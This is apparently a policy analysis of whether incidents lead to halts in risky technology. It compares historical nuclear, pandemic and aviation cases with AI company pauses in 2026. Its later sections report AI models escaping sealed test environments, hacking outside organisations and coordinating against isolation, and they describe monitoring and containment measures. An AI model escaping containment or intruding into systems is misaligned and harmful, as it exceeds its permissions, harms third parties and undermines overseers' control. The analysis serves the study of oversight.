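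The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which includes both Western and communist countries, already had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty. Its board sent two draft conventions to the member states on 22 September, and the member states adopted both four days later, according to the IAEA (1986). The first requires a government to report an accident if radiation might cross a border, and to give the accident's time, place and nature, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It took effect within a month and now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The second covers emergency assistance.

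Five months is very fast for a treaty, but these two required little of anyone. A government that reported an accident could even insist that others keep the information confidential. Hans Blix, the agency's director, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Neither convention shut down any reactors. The IAEA noted that the Soviet Union took technical and regulatory steps on all its Chernobyl-type reactors. The country kept running them, and restarted two of the other units at Chernobyl itself before the end of 1986. The last unit there closed only in 2000.

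Some halts followed at lower levels of government. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and the country closed its remaining plants by 1990. In the United States, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to help plan evacuations around the Seabrook plant just across the state border, largely because of Chernobyl, according to the NRC history. The agency overcame his refusal in 1988 by changing its rules to accept evacuation plans written by the plant's owner. New York State also refused to take part in evacuation planning for the completed Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial operation. The state cited the difficulty of evacuating the island, a problem that Three Mile Island had exposed seven years before Chernobyl.

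Fukushima had almost the reverse outcome, with a weaker international response and much larger national halts. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident had the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear events. The IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan.

Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors offline within four days of the Fukushima accident. Its parliament had first voted to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the reactors' lives against strong opposition. A state election was less than two weeks away. The order was first a three-month moratorium, but a law to close every reactor followed, and the last shut in 2023. A court later ruled that the original order to one plant had been unlawful. Before the accident, Germany already had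 a phase-out proposal, voters who opposed nuclear power and an upcoming election. Countries without these, such as France and the United States, kept their reactors running.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, all of Japan's nuclear reactors were offline by May 2012, though no single order had closed them all. Reactors had to stop regularly for inspection, and local and national authorities would not let them start again. Apart from two that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015, and the country imported expensive gas to replace the electricity. This kind of halt takes much less political effort than an order to stop, because officials only have to withhold a permission that operators already need.

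### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic led to roughly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Within weeks of its arrival, governments closed borders, schools and businesses, which cost far more than any pause in AI training would. They could do this because the danger was immediate, and because each country gained some protection from its own restrictions whatever its neighbours did.

Agreeing on how to prevent the next pandemic has been much slower. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes it as legally binding, but countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. In July 2026 a seventh round of talks on the annex ended without consensus. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states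 on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries wanted anonymous access to genetic sequences, while poorer ones feared giving up their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a new target of May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

As Soares and Yudkowsky point out, the world never banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in May 2025 the United States ordered a suspension of federal funding for it. The order came five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, under a president who favoured the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory. A disaster can evidently contribute to a halt long after the initial alarm has faded, if the politics change.

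The Covid-19 pandemic is the strongest evidence that even a very large disaster may not force a pause in the activity suspected of causing it. Governments shut down much of public life, but they did not stop the kind of virus research that some people suspected had started the pandemic.

### Halts after small events or none

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but that July eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched each type of experiment to a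 level of containment, though some experiments remained off limits.

This moratorium is the clearest counterexample to the claim that abstract dangers don't lead people to act. But only the scientists themselves had to act, and they understood the danger and were few enough to reach with a letter and a conference. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so by waiting they lost some months of research and perhaps a discovery. The organisers had also arranged the meeting at which the moratorium could end.

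In 2012 scientists paused research again, this time on bird flu. Two laboratories, one Dutch and one American, had made versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets. The leading researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. No accident had occurred, and the laboratories that took part were competitors based in several countries.

The American funding pause of 2014 did follow accidents, though they were small and no one fell ill. That summer, government laboratories revealed that they might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain, and had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or easier to catch. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new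 review system.

None of the summer's lapses involved the experiments that the government paused. Critics had been campaigning against those experiments since the ferret studies, so they had a proposal ready when the lapses made laboratory safety a public issue. This fits the accumulation view better than the claim that small incidents create no opportunity for policy change. But the pause affected only around twenty projects, some of which soon got exemptions, and no company's future depended on them.

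### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent wrong data to a new flight-control program, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to revise the software. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

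Even a large incident does not always force a pause. A company and its regulator responded to 189 deaths with an explanation, an instruction and a promised repair, much as AI developers have responded to incidents that killed no one.

The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day and Indonesia followed within hours, while the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the plane airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States did so later that day, citing satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

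The regulator that knew the plane best was among the last to act. It had reasonably asked for evidence of a common cause, but it also oversaw a manufacturer that was very important to the American economy. Other governments could act first because each controls its own airspace, but no government has a similar way to stop a foreign company from training a model in the company's home country.

American airlines could fly the plane again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and pilots' training. Chinese airlines waited until January 2023. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded about 170 planes the next day and soon capped Boeing's monthly production of the model. The FAA responded faster than it had to the crash in Indonesia, probably because the earlier crashes had damaged trust in both Boeing and the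 FAA itself. This is good evidence that past incidents can lower the threshold for the next halt, at least when they involve the same manufacturer and regulator.

### Sputnik and acceleration

Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, hurt no one, but it made an abstract danger feel real to Americans. They had already heard about Soviet nuclear weapons and about a long-range missile test that August, but those reports had not frightened them in the same way.

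Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and begun spending heavily on science education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had roughly tripled. The launch created an opening for policy change, as Kingdon's theory would predict, and the government used it to speed up its space and science programs.

The American public took Sputnik as evidence that a rival was ahead, not that rockets were becoming too dangerous. The nuclear accidents pointed to a hazard in the technology itself, which made it easier to argue for using less of it. People could read an AI incident either way. An agent that escapes during training looks more like a reactor accident, whereas a foreign government with a stolen American model might look more like Sputnik.

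### What the halts have in common

Almost every fast halt came from someone who already had the power to order it. The NRC could withhold licences, aviation regulators could ground planes, and the White House controlled research grants. The Chernobyl conventions did not halt anything, but even they depended on an agency that both sides of the Cold War had already joined. The 1974 moratorium is an exception because Berg and his colleagues could only ask for it, though asking was enough in their small profession.

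A clear cause also helped. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX once it had evidence linking the crashes, while the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made it harder to agree on a remedy. But a pause can cover an activity that didn't cause the incident, as the 2014 funding pause did. Public attention and an existing proposal can make up for a loose connection between the two.

When a halt was temporary, people could usually see how to fix the problem. Boeing could rewrite software, biologists could build safer laboratories, and the NRC could retrain operators. In Germany, no repair would have satisfied opponents of nuclear power, and the moratorium became permanent. Political leaders may find it easier to approve a pause if they can say what will end it. A halt to repair leaky AI test environments would therefore probably be easier to approve than a halt to make models reliably safe, which nobody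 yet knows how to do.

The Montreal Protocol, a binding 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how substitutes can make it easier for an industry to stop making a harmful product. Scientists had warned about the chemicals in 1974, but industry resisted for a decade. Alarm grew in 1985, when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits after concluding that it could develop substitutes. Because the treaty's limits applied to competing producers too, no company had to give up its market to the others.

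Economic cost influences pauses but does not always decide them. Carter put a deadline on the nuclear licensing pause because of oil, and airlines could use other planes while the 737 MAX was grounded. Yet Japan did without nearly all its nuclear power for years, and governments in 2020 accepted the deepest recession in decades. People will accept a very high cost if they think the danger is close and that stopping will protect them. They would have to believe both after an AI incident to accept a costly pause in development.

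Harm across borders seems to matter mainly for treaties, while individual countries imposed the fastest halts. This helps explain why Chernobyl led to two conventions and Three Mile Island to none. But those conventions were not demanding, and COVID-19 spread worldwide without producing a quick agreement.

### How far the comparison goes

Many of these cases are famous because of what happened afterwards, and incidents that nobody acted on are much harder to find. According to the NRC history, for example, malfunctions similar to the one at Three Mile Island had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information or passed it on. A fair test would count how many of a field's serious incidents, including the forgotten ones, led to a halt. The proportion would almost certainly be far lower than the table suggests. The shared conditions also come from the same few cases they are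 meant to explain, so they are useful for spotting obstacles but can't provide a probability.

A halt would also work differently in AI than in these fields. A grounded plane is no longer dangerous, and regulators can see that it is on the ground. They would have much more trouble checking that a company had stopped training a model, and stopping would do nothing about a copy someone had already stolen. Reactor designs changed little during the licensing pause of 1979 and 1980, whereas several generations of AI models appear in the same number of months. A pause of that length would therefore hold back much more progress in AI, and competitors who ignored it would gain much more.

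That last difference is the most serious, because most of these halts stopped a product or a stream of funding without giving a rival the chance to win a decisive race. Airbus kept selling airliners while Boeing's were grounded, but Boeing did not fear that Airbus would end the competition for good. Many people in AI do fear something like that, both between companies and between the United States and China.

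The nearest precedent for a halt between rivals is the moratorium on nuclear tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test exposed Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, and one crew member died. Protests against testing grew over the next four years. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, though no treaty bound them to do so. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union began a large series of tests in September 1961 that it had prepared in secret. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

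The United States and the Soviet Union tried again after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a near miss that killed few people but could have killed hundreds of millions. Ten months later they signed a binding treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they kept to it. But each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, and underground tests, which were harder to verify, remained legal. Both countries used underground tests to develop new weapons for decades.

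## What AI companies paused after the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody died, and no theft of a leading model came to light. OpenAI and Anthropic still stopped some of their training, though most of their work went on, and Meta delayed a release. As far as outsiders can tell, Google repaired the fault, explained it and continued development as planned. If small incidents did not change companies' plans, all four would have done the same.

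### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's first pause

In July OpenAI was testing the cyberattack abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that it had not released. It had removed the models' usual safeguards because it meant to keep the models inside a sealed test environment. The models got onto the open internet and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). They then broke into its data-processing systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

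KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have dealt with the matter privately.

OpenAI first cut off research runs that had a path to the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped some RL training for two weeks. The largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold that day (Deutscher, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, 2026). It restarted on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is fair, since smaller runs continued.

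Some of the changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its models' internal activity and tool use. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and staff have 30 minutes to stop the behaviour unless they can rule out malice. Deutscher estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Unlike the two weeks of lost RL training, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does. Staff also now have a standing rule for very small pauses, so they don't have to debate whether each incident is serious enough for one.

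### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI based its August measures on both the July attack and a rule it had already written in its *Preparedness Framework*. In Deutscher's summary, a model is at the "Critical" level for cyberattack if, without human help, it can find zero-day vulnerabilities even in specially secured systems and break in through them. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

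OpenAI tests a model against the threshold during development. If the model reaches the threshold, any work that lacks the required safeguards has to wait, so the rule can cause a pause without an incident.

In early August, internal tests of Astra suggested large advances in its ability to program and carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI paused some of its work on the model within days. It first said that Astra might have reached the Critical level, then confirmed the classification on 1 September. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, it began releasing the model to selected customers, as AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported. The rule required safeguards but set no minimum length for a pause, so work could resume as soon as OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough.

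A written threshold avoids much of the argument that follows an incident, because the company has already decided which result would be alarming and what it must then do. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. The rule also did not prevent the July attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, because OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level before Astra. A less capable model can still do damage if its test environment fails to contain it and its developer has switched off its safeguards.

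### The September escape and the shelved release

OpenAI's repairs after July were incomplete. It reduced the number of connections through which models in training or testing might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. In September an agent in training got out of its training environment, which led to the 11-day pause. According to Business Standard, AI agents that OpenAI used to attack its training environments found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services, each of which gave the agents limited internet access.

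After the July incident, OpenAI tried to make its connections safer. After the September incident, it cut frontier training off from the internet. This fits the accumulation view fairly well, because the second incident did much less harm but led to the more drastic remedy.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause lasted three times as long as it did.

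News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers could still use the earlier version of Astra.

### Anthropic's halted tests

Nine days after OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The breaches had happened earlier in the year, and Anthropic had paused nothing at the time, apparently because nobody there had noticed them.

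On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that after the incidents it had halted outside partners' cyberattack tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own in-house tests (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic said it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests.

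Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old work. This paused product development more than frontier research, but the condition for ending it was clearer than for most of the training pauses.

On 26 October Anthropic published the filing for its stock market debut, which described tests in which four models reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one case a model gained administrator access to an outside system and viewed somebody's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. Some of these failures may be the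 July breaches described in more detail, because the filing lists the same response as the August announcement, although NDTV calls them previously undisclosed. The length of the sessions also shows why Anthropic wanted real-time monitoring.

### Whether Anthropic delayed pretraining once or twice

The same filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a new frontier base model for more than a month to better protect its weights and other secrets from theft. On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay from November to January.

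These are probably the same delay. Both concern pretraining of a new frontier model and have weight security as a main reason, and six weeks is consistent with "more than a month". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, treats them as one delay that Anthropic disclosed first to investors and then to everybody else. The prospectus still mentioned the delay on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

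The filing and Amodei's essay might describe two separate delays, which would add up to more than ten weeks. NDTV wrote in October that Anthropic had "paused" training for more than a month, which sounds like a pause that had already ended, while the delay in Amodei's essay had not yet begun. But Anthropic could have used the filing's wording to describe a decision it had just made to move a November start to January, and Amodei mentions no earlier delay where he announces this one.

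If there was only one delay, Anthropic had decided on it and told investors by 26 October, so a sudden alarm in late November, such as one over encryption, could not have caused it. Just before the announcement, rumours spread that Anthropic had found ways to use AI to defeat encryption, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts think they are overblown.

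Anthropic has used the time to move staff and rebuild its systems. It had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, though it had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only three weeks before it announced the hold.

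Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. If so, the delay would be an ordinary gap in the schedule.

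The filing is some evidence against this suspicion. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. Amodei says the company has also begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They may be able to confirm the dates.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares because a major stock index was adding the company that day.

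### What Meta and Google did

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta said the test, run by the security start-up Irregular, had been misconfigured in a way that let the model reach the internet. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta is not known to have stopped any training.

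Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test of its cyberattack abilities. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, so the incident put no public pressure on the company for four months. No pause at Google is publicly known. The company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but this is a polemical article and its count may be unreliable.

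The kind of incident may explain part of the difference. ABC News noted in August that OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test, while in the other cases known by then somebody had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. OpenAI had to explain why its barrier had failed, whereas a company can close a connection that someone left open and say the problem is solved. Anthropic's breaches were of this second, more excusable kind, but it still paused some reinforcement learning, so the kind of incident does not determine what a company will do.

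### Which pauses the incidents forced

The table covers the main incidents and pauses at the four companies. Two of the pauses followed test results, and one followed a company's decision to raise its standards.

| Event | Harm | What stopped | How long | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, July | Intrusion into another company's data systems | Some RL training, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks for RL, until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs | The attack and Astra's possible "Critical" rating |
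| OpenAI's test results for Astra, August | None | Some testing and other internal work on Astra | Under four weeks from warning to release | Work that met stricter security rules | The "Critical" threshold |
| OpenAI's agent reaches a chatbot, September | None reported | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Service to customers | The escape |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None reported | Its planned October release | Indefinite | Sale of the earlier Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
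| Anthropic's breaches, disclosed in July | Intrusion into three organisations' systems | Cyberattack tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Other RL and new releases | Time to improve monitoring and isolation |
| Anthropic's higher security standard, autumn | None | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Weight security and alignment |
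| Meta's breach, disclosed in August | Intrusion into one company | Release of a Muse model | Not known | Training, as far as is known | Safety and security concerns |
| Google's breaches in May, disclosed in September | Intrusion into three companies | Nothing known | – | New releases | – |

Anthropic's halted tests are the clearest case of a pause that would not have happened without an incident. Before disclosing the halt, the company had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails, so there is no sign that it would have stopped this work anyway. However, it halted the tests only after searching the records and finding the breaches. OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier had given every developer a reason to search.

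OpenAI's September pause is nearly as clear a case of a forced pause. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected it with earlier incidents involving US government websites. The disclosure of those incidents may have made OpenAI quicker to stop. Because they involved its own agents, the pause still counts as forced, though perhaps by several events together.

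The August measures are harder to attribute because they had two causes, the attack and Astra's test scores. The attack exposed weak test environments and training that did too little to discourage hacking. OpenAI needed time to fix both, which could explain much of the two-week stop in RL. The hold on the largest run probably had more to do with Astra's scores, since a larger run would likely produce an even more capable model. The pause in work on Astra itself did not depend on an incident.

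The two escapes may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. No outside victim forced that decision, but the model exceeded its instructions in internal tests, which looks more alarming after the escapes. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have released the same model a year earlier.

Amodei denied that an incident, or even a "credible concern" that one had occurred, caused the pretraining delay. His denial is plausible, because the delay was mainly meant to keep thieves out, and the summer's breaches involved agents escaping. But the breaches may have contributed indirectly by leading Anthropic to raise its security standard, which it did within three months of disclosing them.

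In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. If that is the company's general policy, it presumably had a more specific reason to delay pretraining without any promise from its rivals, and a serious security weakness would be one.

Meta has not publicly tied its delayed release to the breach, so there is little evidence on whether the breach caused it, and Google is not known to have paused anything. That leaves only two stops in training or testing that are clearly linked to an incident. Both ended within weeks, although some of Anthropic's riskier RL environments stayed paused longer. The delay in pretraining has the weakest link to any incident.

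### Whether the frontier slowed

Release dates show little sign of a slowdown, but they mostly reflect work done months earlier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, and Google released its Gemini 4 series over the same autumn. If Anthropic starts pretraining its next model in January instead of November, customers will not notice until some time in 2027.

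Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on work that METR staff did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

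Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many test scores.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little a short pause changes at that speed. Suppose Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks of the year and worked at double the old pace for the other 46. Its average pace over the year would still have been about 1.8 times the old one:

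2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

With METR's lower figure of 1.3, the result would be about 1.15, which is still faster than before. The actual halts left much of the research running. They may have kept Anthropic from accelerating more, but would not have returned it to its earlier speed.

METR's finding has weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

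The estimate also depends on whose models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a little-known website, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. All of these figures are above 1, so none suggests that the frontier slowed, but the lowest is close to no change.

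In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the released models alone are compatible with a steady pace and a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear once METR adds the internal models. A slowdown could be just as hard for outsiders to see from public releases, at least for some months.

According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. This fits Lifland's view that a waiting period on the use of new models slows progress more than a delay in pretraining. However, Anthropic's 14-day trial of such a period exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research.

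Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a counterpart to OpenAI's framework, also has a threshold for this danger, which refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands. When Amodei explained the pretraining delay at the end of November, he gave security and alignment as the main reasons.

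## How governments and the public responded, and who could order a pause

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

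The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party.

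In August, Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development at once and warned that Congress might otherwise intervene, according to an OECD summary, *Bernie Sanders Urges Leading AI Companies to Pause Development Amid Safety Concerns*. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place and permanently ban superintelligence. By December, he was calling AI development a national emergency.

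### Trump, the accord and a stalled Congress

After Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, several of his rivals backed him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump called the danger "a hoax". Trump argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that the only safeguard it needed was a strong and smart president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission.

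Sacks was right about company pauses, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some work without asking anyone. But no company can make its rivals stop, so his advice could not produce a general pause.

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It gives nobody the power to halt a model. The accord is voluntary and relies mostly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

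The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating the leading developers when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. The Republicans who controlled it had focused on supporting innovation, and members of both parties disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Lawmakers also disagreed about who should write a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

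### What voters and polls supported

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

That question combined two subjects. Many people who dislike data centres are worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and may have no opinion on how fast OpenAI trains its models. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that communities also voted on dozens of local measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Crowell & Moring put the number at more than 40. These votes were about buildings and their local effects, so they give little evidence of support for a pause in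 AI research.

National polls come closer to the question:

- **Speed.** In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers and global problems, cites a similar figure of 67%, with only 2% saying that AI was advancing too slowly.
- **Safety rules.** 80,000 Hours also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.
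- **Candidates.** The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said its own polling just before the election found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

None of these questions was about whether people wanted development to stop. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a halt or might be satisfied with better testing. The safety-rules question did include a downside, but only slower development. Almost any candidate, including one who opposed every AI bill in Congress, could claim to "support AI safety".

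Support for safety rules also seems to have been high before the incidents. A Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 found the same share, 80%, in favour of keeping AI safety rules even if development slowed. The incidents may have made people care more about the subject when they voted, but probably did not create the majority.

Campaigners are now testing public support for a full halt. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to stop all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws.

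### How much the incidents changed

The clearest political effect of the July attack was the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the attack as a reason for it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The speed suggests that they had a proposal ready, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

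However, the bill as introduced might not have applied to the attack that evidently helped to launch it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack involved an unreleased model and began during an internal test.

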